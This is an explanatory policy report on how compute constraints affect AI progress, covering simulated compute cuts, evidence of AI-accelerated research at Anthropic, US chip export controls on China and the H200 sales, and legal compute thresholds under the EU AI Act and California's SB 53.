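The project's researchers compared two labs that reach the same milestone. One then keeps its compute constant. The other permanently loses nine-tenths of its compute, with the same proportional cut to experiments, running AI researchers and final training. Neither adds human staff. In the median simulation, the lab with the cut takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

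The sixfold slowdown is relative to a lab whose compute is already frozen, and would be larger relative to a lab whose compute keeps growing. When the cut came about two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown was closer to fivefold. At that rate, progress that takes two years under a freeze would take ten years with the cut.

A short derivation gives nearly the same result as the simulations. The growth rate of effective compute is A × T / Q, so cutting T tenfold immediately cuts the growth rate tenfold. Software efficiency then grows faster than effective compute, which raises the ratio A / Q, so the growth rate partly recovers. It settles when effective compute and software efficiency grow at the same rate.

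Let N be the slowdown once both labs have settled, measured at the same level of effective compute. The lab with the cut has a tenth of the training compute and grows N times more slowly. For A × T / Q to match that growth rate, its software efficiency must be 10/N times that of the frozen lab. With N = 5, it needs twice the software efficiency to build an equally capable model.

Better methods are harder to improve on. Software efficiency grows at a rate equal to research effort divided by A^β, where β again sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor r, then

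N = r × (10/N)^β,

which rearranges to

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

If ideas never get harder to find, β is zero and N equals r, so only the loss of research effort matters. If software has almost no room to improve, β is very large and N approaches 10, the full size of the cut.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| r = 5 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

The value r = 2.5 comes from the project's assumption about experiment compute. With β at 1 or 2, it gives slowdowns close to the simulated median. However, the project's other figures suggest a lower β. When growth is steady, β equals the logarithmic growth rate of research effort divided by that of software efficiency. The growth factors from the freeze exercise imply that research effort rises about 1.6-fold a year. If software efficiency rises 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, β is about 0.2 to 0.4, and r = 2.5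 then gives a slowdown of 3.2 to 3.7. A sixfold slowdown would require an r of about 5.

The simulations probably reach six because they treat experiment compute as a tighter constraint once AI does most of the coding. If so, the estimate depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips hampers research at a lab with plenty of AI labour.

### Which inputs come from data

METR's time horizons and the estimates of past growth in compute and software efficiency are based largely on data. Most of the spread in the slowdown factor comes from uncertainty about the current rate of software progress, partly because β depends on that rate.

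The next most important input is the effect of experiment compute on research, which the project estimated by polling AI researchers. They know the work well, but probably few of them have seen a leading lab lose 90% of its compute. The project also asked about gains from more compute, but the loss from a cut may not be the same size.

Other inputs are matters of judgement, such as the time horizon at which coding becomes fully automatic, the shape of the trend and the future growth of compute and staff. The project acknowledges that many of its parameter values are "intuitive guesses" and lets users replace them. The simulated interval of 3.5 to 8 reflects the ranges the project's members chose, so it understates the uncertainty if they overlooked something.

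The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies the model to draft rules that would make companies spend 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research. The paper assumes that some of the safety research would also advance capabilities, so the effect would be like leaving 10% of compute for capabilities work.

### Whether AI researchers can replace chips

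Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far AI labour could speed up research if the supply of chips stayed fixed. It uses a standard formula from economics:

speed = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is compute, L is the amount of human and AI research labour, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, research requires both, and adding labour alone can raise research speed only up to a limit.

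| ρ | Highest possible speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, to argue that software progress without new chips would soon run out. Forethought thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

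One of its reasons is that the industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could raise research labour by a factor of thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers but not of having smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

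Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can run more of them. This would help less if the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of those. Forethought counters that algorithms did not improve more slowly over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is a good argument against the claim that the number of near-frontier experiments strictly limits progress, but it is weaker evidence about a freeze, since total compute rose throughout the decade.

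Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, with no new hardware. It separately estimates that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The AI Futures Model limits coding more tightly. Without more compute, coding can raise research effort at most 15-fold, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26 in Forethought's formula. Better research taste can still raise progress beyond that limit.

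Under the same formula, the polled figure of 2.5 may be too low for a cut. With ρ at −0.4, ten times the compute makes research about 2.4 times as fast, close to the polled figure, but a tenth of the compute slows it by a factor of 4.1. With β at 0.4, that loss raises the slowdown factor from 3.7 to 5.3.

When ρ is below zero, adding AI labour makes research more sensitive to a cut in compute. With ρ at −0.2 and today's labour, a tenfold cut slows research 3.6-fold. With a thousand times as much labour, the same cut slows it 6.8-fold, because the lab has far too few chips to test its researchers' ideas. The 6.8-fold figure assumes that the lab keeps all its AI researchers, but they run on chips too. If their number also fell tenfold, the formula would give a tenfold slowdown at any value of ρ.

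### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Until recently, there was little data on labs where AI does much of the research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

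The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding, which matters most for a freeze.

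Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Training compute also contributes to progress and did not speed up, so software progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and ρ is zero, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates an increase of four to nine times. The current figure may be nearer ten because ideas have become harder to find since the acceleration began.

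In a July note, METR (2026) gave a lower figure, guessing that overall research and development would double if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Much of the gap may arise because the two figures refer to doublings of different things. METR's measure excludes growth in compute, and under Cotra's rule, doubling software progress alone would take a fourfold increase in labour.

### How automation changes the effect of a freeze

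If Cotra is right about software progress, a freeze would do less at first than it would have two years ago. Suppose training compute and software once contributed equally to progress. If total progress has since doubled while training compute's contribution stayed the same, software now supplies three-quarters of it. A freeze on training compute growth would then initially remove a quarter of progress instead of half.

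The later effect depends on ρ. If ρ is −0.4, research can never go more than about six times as fast as before AI assistance unless compute grows. A lab already at three times its old speed could double its speed only once more, and would then slow down as ideas became harder to find. If ρ is −0.2, the lab would have more than three doublings left and might reach the Automated Coder, or go well beyond it, before the ceiling limited its speed. If ρ is zero, a freeze would delay progress only while AI labour did not make up for the missing compute.

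We can't tell from METR's assessment which of these is right, because it describes a company whose compute was still growing. But it is evidence against the lowest estimates. At ρ = −1, no amount of labour could more than double the speed of research, which would be hard to reconcile with software progress at 2.5 to 3 times its old pace.

Knowing how much labour is behind the acceleration would help more in estimating ρ. In Forethought's formula, making software progress three times as fast takes 9 times the labour if ρ is zero, 12 times if it is −0.2 and 22 times if it is −0.4. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Measuring researchers' productivity in a controlled study, along with the pace of software progress, would narrow the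 range of ρ without a freeze on compute.

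## US controls on chip exports to China

Export controls give a government less direct power over a lab's compute than the AI Futures Project had in its model, where it could cut compute tenfold by changing a number. The controls change the terms on which companies may sell chips, and a foreign developer's compute then depends on what sellers, smugglers, cloud companies and the developer's own government do. The United States has controlled chip exports to China for four years. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there. That decision is especially useful to forecasters because two research groups published estimates of how much the sales would add to China's compute.

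### The controls from 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips but the same processing power. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, testified to Congress in 2025 that officials had realised by December 2022 that continued sales of the A800 and H800 would defeat the policy's purpose. The department did not block those chips until October 2023.

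Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for Chinese buyers. The US government imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. The H200 is a 2024 chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that American companies were buying. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts its power at almost six times the H20's. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the detailed rule in January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, exporters have to show that a sale delays no American order, and shipments of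 a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. That same month, support grew in Congress for restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals about what the United States was trying to achieve.

Chinese companies could generally rent chips in other countries legally until BIS restricted the practice on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each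 operation. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because BIS sees a risk that they would pass chips on.

### Estimating what H200 sales would add

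IFP compared the compute that the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026 under nine export scenarios. Each starts with an assumed Chinese budget, including up to $15 billion in state subsidies. That budget buys about 70% as much training compute when spent on H200 clusters as it would on clusters of top Blackwell chips. IFP then adds Huawei's output, which it estimates at 1–2% of American production in 2026, and some smuggled Blackwells. If chipmakers can't expand production, the chips they make for China reduce American supply.

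With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. The range is wide because Blackwells can do fast 4-bit arithmetic, which Hoppers can't, and it was unclear how widely AI companies would use it. With unlimited H200 sales to China, the American advantage would fall to 1.3 to 4.0 times in 8-bit arithmetic, or 2.1 to 6.7 times if American companies use 4-bit arithmetic widely. The exact advantage within these two ranges depends on the size of Chinese demand.

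The January rule capped H200 exports to China at half the number sold to the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) bases its estimate of the cap on about 2.1 million H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If three-quarters went to the United States, the cap would be about 790,000. Allowing for undercounting and for a similar AMD chip, it could be as high as a million, which would give China about four times the computing power it could manufacture for itself that year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated the cap at 890,000. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline.

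That percentage depends heavily on the baseline. If 890,000 H200s amount to a rise of over 250%, the baseline is worth fewer than 356,000 of them. China's installed stock was already much larger, at about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as implied by the figures in Epoch AI's smuggling study. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, which is the same as that of an H200, so sales at the cap would have added about 47% to this stock. The IAPS baseline therefore looks like roughly a year's new supply. A rise of 250% is 1.8 doublings and a rise of 47% is 0.55, so a forecaster who used the 250% figure in a model based on installed stock would overstate the effect more than threefold.

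**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 of the 1.9 million, about a third, were smuggled, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines two estimates, with medians of 530,000 and 700,000. One counts chips leaving legitimate supply chains. It starts with indictments and news reports covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents and scales that number up, assuming that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The other multiplies the number of grey-market vendors inside China by the volume each one sells.

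Smuggling also changes with policy. Over about three months in 2025, while the US was restricting the H20, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China. Legal H200s would presumably have replaced some smuggled chips, in which case each one sold would have added less than one H200's worth of computing power to China's total.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and calls these assumptions very aggressive. Even so, Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The officials who allowed the H200 sales reportedly thought that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*.

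An H200 has about 32% more processing power than a 910C, so two million 910Cs would be worth about 1.5 million H200s. IFP's comparison implies Chinese production worth only about 250,000 H200s. A million H200s would add 400% to the smaller figure but only 66% to the larger one. Two people who agree about how compute affects AI could therefore disagree about the sale because they have different estimates of what Chinese factories can make.

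**Overseas data centres.** Epoch AI counts chips inside China but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. This distinction became important for the H200. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each approved company, but that most of them have to stay outside mainland China. A chip in Malaysia, for example, could increase a Chinese developer's compute without increasing the amount located in China.

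**Production diverted from American buyers.** IFP found only weak public evidence that selling China the roughly 700,000 H200s Nvidia had in stock in late 2025 would deprive American customers, who had mostly moved on to Blackwells. Selling newly made H200s could deprive them, because the makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026. An H200 needs six stacks of this memory, and a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs eight of the same type, so each new H200 uses up the memory for three-quarters of a B200. For each new H200 sold, China gains 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the United States forgoes 3,375 trillion (0.75 × 4,500), or 1.7 times as much. This is the maximum loss, because it assumes that memory makers cannot raise output at all.

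The American loss would change the balance between the two countries less than China's gain would. Epoch AI's figures imply about 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and IFP places roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States. The American stock would then be about 16.5 million, 8.7 times China's. If Nvidia made 890,000 new H200s for China, China's gain alone would reduce the ratio to 5.9. Subtracting the largest possible American loss as well would reduce it to 5.4.

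### Few H200s reached China

Both groups worked out what the American rule would permit, but the number of chips that arrived depended on Chinese import rules. Nvidia stopped making H200s in early March 2026 while it waited for Beijing's approval, then restarted later that month. On 14 July, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

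By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and some 600,000 were in Hong Kong. Beijing was withholding approval for large imports because it did not want to rely more on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps under 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running models.

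If "several" means five companies, about 50,000 H200s had arrived through approved channels. That is 6% of the IAPS cap and would add about 3% to China's stock, compared with 47% for the full cap.

The cap estimates were conditional, so low deliveries do not make them wrong, but they would have misled anyone who took them as forecasts. IFP had expected Chinese AI companies to keep wanting to buy in volume. It noted that Beijing had banned the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, but thought the H200 was different because China had no competitor to it and had not restricted it. A forecast needed a probability that Beijing would refuse the chips. For example, with a 30% chance of sales at the cap and a 70% chance of sales of 50,000, the expected number is about 300,000. A planner would still need to see both outcomes, because neither is close to the average.

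This forecast would have failed even if the forecaster had known exactly how compute produces AI capability, because it would have started with 890,000 chips instead of 50,000.

Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March. If those are among the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, American buyers may have missed out on up to 187,500 B200s because Nvidia made H200s that nobody was using. A simple comparison between selling the chips and not selling them would miss this outcome.

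Chinese companies looked for substitutes in the meantime. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls. A forecast of China's compute in 2027 would have to include these cards too.

### From a compute ratio to months of lag

The IFP and IAPS estimates cover only compute. Most policy-makers would also want to know how much sooner China would have a given capability. To work that out, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the extra compute goes into training, how much each doubling of compute improves capability, and how fast the frontier is moving, which is needed to convert a capability gain into months.

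The calculation below is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that training compute rises in proportion to China's stock of 1.9 million H100-equivalents. It also assumes that each doubling of training compute adds 2.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in the comparison of Meta's Llama models, and that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, as on Epoch AI's trend line.

| H200s delivered | Increase in China's stock | Doublings | Points gained | Reduction in lag |
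|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3% | 0.04 | 0.1 | about 2 days |
| 200,000 | 11% | 0.14 | 0.3 | about 9 days |
| 890,000 | 47% | 0.55 | 1.3 | 1.1 months |

The Llama comparison gave 1.4 to 3.2 points per doubling, so the last figure ranges from 0.7 to 1.5 months. That figure could roughly double if more compute also sped up the discovery of better methods.

A national total may be the wrong input, though, because a country's best model comes from one company. Suppose a leading Chinese lab has 50,000 H100-equivalents and receives another 100,000. Its compute triples, which is 1.6 doublings, and the lag falls by more than three months. IAPS says DeepSeek would need just 280,000 H200s to match xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as of March 2026. Who gets the chips may therefore matter more than the size of the cap. With 10,000 going to each of several companies, the effect on any one of them was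 probably small.

### The measured gap

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

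The gap then seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's trend line for frontier models passed the score of China's Kimi K3 in early February, about five months before K3 came out. In July, the headline of Stenlund (2026), *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, gave a similar figure of four months. On 26 October, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, three points below the best American model.

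Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend on where an index's zero point is. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 is 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5. That is only 3.2% of Fable's score, but the frontier takes about four and a half months to rise that far. The percentage would also shrink as scores rose, even if the lag in months stayed the same.

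The illustration's conversion puts the whole gap at about six and a half months, because an American stock 8.7 times China's is 3.1 doublings larger, which is worth about 7.5 points. This is close to the measured average, but the match may be luck. The estimate would be 3.7 months at 1.4 points per doubling and 8.5 months at 3.2 points.

The conversion fits individual models much less well. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and xAI's Grok 4 both came out in July 2025. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much training compute, according to Epoch AI's data from December 2025, though that estimate is speculative. At 2.4 points per doubling, Grok 4 should have scored 16 points higher. It scored 2.2 points higher, and the confidence intervals overlap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August, used about as much training compute as the Qwen model by Epoch's estimates and scored 5.6 points lower.

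Differences in method can evidently outweigh large differences in compute when the models come from different companies.

### Why a small gap is compatible with a large effect

The effect of the controls is the difference between today's Chinese models and those that would exist without the controls, whereas the measured gap is between Chinese and American models. A five-month gap could be entirely due to the controls, if Chinese developers would have caught up by now with unrestricted access to chips, or not due to them at all, if those developers would have been five months behind anyway.

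**Distillation** makes the effect of chip controls harder to see. A developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them, which takes far less compute than finding good answers by trial and error. Its model's score then depends partly on how good the stronger model is. In a hypothetical example, the best American model scores 160, and a Chinese lab can reach 155 by distilling it, however many chips the lab has. Using only its own methods, the lab would reach 150 with unrestricted chips and 145 under the controls. The lab therefore distils and scores 155 with or without the controls, so they appear to have no effect. If the American company then keeps its best models private or blocks distillation, the lab scores 145 under the controls, five points less than it would with unrestricted chips.

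The example suggests that forecasters should consider chip controls and measures against distillation together. It also suggests that distillation helps developers stay close behind the leaders more than it helps them take the lead. Benchmark scores alone can't show how much of a result like Qwen's came from distillation and how much from good engineering.

**Efficiency gains** are another way to make up for missing chips. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by ChinaTechNews, American labs rely on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese firms take a leaner approach. If scarcity caused some of that efficiency, the export controls themselves produced a gain that offsets some of the loss. The offset lasts until American labs adopt the same methods, after which the difference in compute has its full effect again. Chinese developers publish many of their models, which makes copying easier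 in both directions.

Delays in imposing controls matter too, because companies keep the chips they already have. DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, bought chips early, when only four other companies in China owned as many, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. IFP estimates that developers have used each generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years. An H800 that a Chinese company bought in September 2023, the month before Washington blocked it, could therefore still be used to train frontier models in 2027.

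### The dispute over the controls

Supporters of the controls can point to signs of scarcity. AsiaOne reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan in mainland China in late October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's import limits caused part of that rise, but servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans, cost more than 20 million yuan. Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement. IFP notes that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the Chinese government made it work with Huawei.

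CFR expects the shortage to get worse because Chinese demand is growing exponentially and Huawei's output is falling relative to Nvidia's. It puts Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. If China's total stock fell behind by the same factor, the lag would grow by a little under three months, using the conversion above.

Another good argument from supporters is that the lag of the best model measures only part of what chips do, because a country also needs compute to run its models. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. The controls could greatly limit how many people and AI agents use Chinese models while hardly affecting the best model's benchmark score, and a forecast that reports only the lag in months would miss this effect.

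Critics argue that Chinese companies adapt. Four years after the first chip controls, the capability gap is near its smallest on record, and it narrowed during 2026 even though almost none of the permitted H200s arrived. If large differences in compute led quickly to large differences in capability, the gap should have widened. The controls also created a market for smugglers and gave Chinese companies a reason to support Huawei. IFP cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would raise its output for Huawei about 2.75-fold during 2026.

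IFP replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency with or without American chips. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 after Washington allowed its export supports this. But it also fits the critics' account, in which Beijing learned from years of controls not to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

Evidence from prices and smuggling shows that the controls reduced China's compute, though Beijing's import limits now account for part of the shortage. The evidence on capability is much weaker. The narrowing gap is evidence against a large, immediate effect on China's best models, but it is little help in predicting the effect in 2028 or what would happen if distillation became harder.

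### Comparisons that could measure the effect

Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first chip controls of October 2022, so it can't be used to compare the gap before and after the controls. A rough alternative is to compare Chinese developers with those in other countries. The French company Mistral can buy any chip it can afford, but its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025 in Epoch AI's data, against 141.8 for the version of DeepSeek-R1 released that month. Access to chips is therefore not enough to keep a developer near the frontier. But France is a poor stand-in for an unrestricted China, because the two countries differ in money, engineers and much else.

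Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be better. Some received H200s in the summer of 2026 and others did not, so a researcher could check whether the first group's models improved faster afterwards. But Beijing chose the recipients and may have picked the companies it expected to do best, so faster improvement would not by itself show that the added compute caused it.

The remote-access rule may provide a cleaner test because Chinese developers differ in how much compute they rent abroad. Its 90-day deadline falls in mid-February 2027. If compute matters as much as the rule's supporters believe, the developers that relied most on overseas chips should progress more slowly relative to the others in the year after the deadline than they did before it. The test would need data on who rented what, and it would fail if the companies found other chips or if BIS granted most of the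 licences. Forecasters could improve it by publishing their predictions before the deadline, with separate numbers for the compute each developer loses and the resulting capability. If a prediction proved wrong, they could then tell whether they had misjudged the loss of compute or its effect on capability.

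## Legal compute thresholds and caps on experiments

Export controls limit the chips that reach a country. Other rules apply to how much compute a developer uses for one model or experiment, however many chips it owns. A threshold imposes legal duties on a developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, while a cap forbids the developer to exceed the set amount.

Compute thresholds and caps on experiments require different forecasts. A regulator in charge of a threshold wants to know how many models it will have to supervise, which a forecaster can estimate without knowing what the models can do. A government considering a cap wants to know how much the cap would slow AI down, and that depends on how compute affects both capability and the discovery of better methods.

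### Thresholds in current law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Their strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework also used 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

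In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed these thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with the world's total AI compute, which they assume will grow 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two figures. The compute used to train notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast put future growth in AI compute at 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one. They assign 40% of compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.

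Kumar and Manning next divide the year's training compute among models of different sizes. Based on past years, they assume that the largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of the total. In 2023, for example, the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 of the total 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. They also found that models ten times as large receive, as a group, about ten times as much compute, so models within a factor of ten of the largest use about 90% of all training compute. Finally, a simulation draws models at random from each size band until the band's compute runs out, and counts the models above the threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

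The regularity leads to a simple formula. Kumar and Manning don't write it down, but it follows from their assumptions. If compute is spread evenly across the range of sizes, the number of models at each size is inversely proportional to the size, and

new models above the line in a year = (1/s) × ln(M/X).

M is the compute of the year's largest training run, s is that run's share of all training compute, X is the threshold, and ln is the natural logarithm. If s is 16%, the middle of its range for 2025 to 2028, about 15 models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run's compute. The simulation's median is 14 to 16 models.

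Under the formula, the forecast total grows faster each year, but not exponentially. M grows about fourfold a year, so each year brings roughly nine more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
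| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025, including two above 10^26. If releases had continued at that pace, the total above 10^25 would have reached 45 at the end of 2025, exactly the median forecast. This match is encouraging, but it relies on less than four months of data. Kumar and Manning also report that their 90% intervals contain every count from 2020 to 2023, but they fitted the model to data from those years, which weakens this evidence.

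The number of models that regulators have to supervise could be higher or lower than these counts. For instance, the EU does not regulate a model available only in China, but it may regulate companies that modify someone else's model. Epoch AI's database also includes only notable models, so the medians are probably somewhat low.

### What a compute policy does to the count

Forecasting the count under a given policy doesn't require estimating how compute affects capability. Suppose a policy halves the growth rate of training compute from the start of 2027, and the largest run keeps the same share of it. The formula then gives about four fewer new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and nine fewer in 2028, so the total at the end of 2028 would be about 152 instead of 165. The effect is small because the count depends on the logarithm of M. A slowdown that drove smaller developers out of the market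 would raise s and reduce the count further.

Regulators could keep the number of new models above the threshold steady by setting it relative to the largest model so far, for example at a tenth of that model's compute. M/X is then constant, and Kumar and Manning's median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. But a relative threshold rises as the largest models grow, so a model just as dangerous as one that regulators supervised three years earlier could fall below it.

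Training compute alone doesn't show whether a legal threshold still separates dangerous models from safe ones, because that depends on what the models can do. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in about 25 months. The new model would fall outside California's SB 53, even if it had the capabilities that worry legislators there today.

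### Staying below the line

A developer that planned a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could halve it and avoid the EU's duties. Judging by the comparison of Meta's Llama models, that would lower the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 2.4 points, which the frontier gains in about two months. The formula implies that only about four models a year fall between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so even if all their developers halved their runs, the number of models above the threshold would not change much. Such reductions would matter more under a cap, because developers could not choose to accept the duties instead.

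Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a large body of text. They can train it further with reinforcement learning, and a finished reasoning model uses more compute on every problem. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that frontier AI laws assumed larger pretraining runs would produce better models, just as companies were turning to reasoning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model, while reinforcement learning produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

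Developers can't get under the legal thresholds just by moving compute into reinforcement learning, because the EU and California both count it towards the total. Neither counts the compute used to run a model once it is in service. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with a much higher running cost. The European and Californian thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

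### How many discoveries a cap would have stopped

A cap on the final training run limits capability directly. Some proposals would also cap experiments, to stop developers from finding methods that make small training runs dangerous. Barnett tested how much a cap on experiments would achieve by listing 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett worked out how many operations the experiments in the paper that introduced it had used, and how fast the hardware was.

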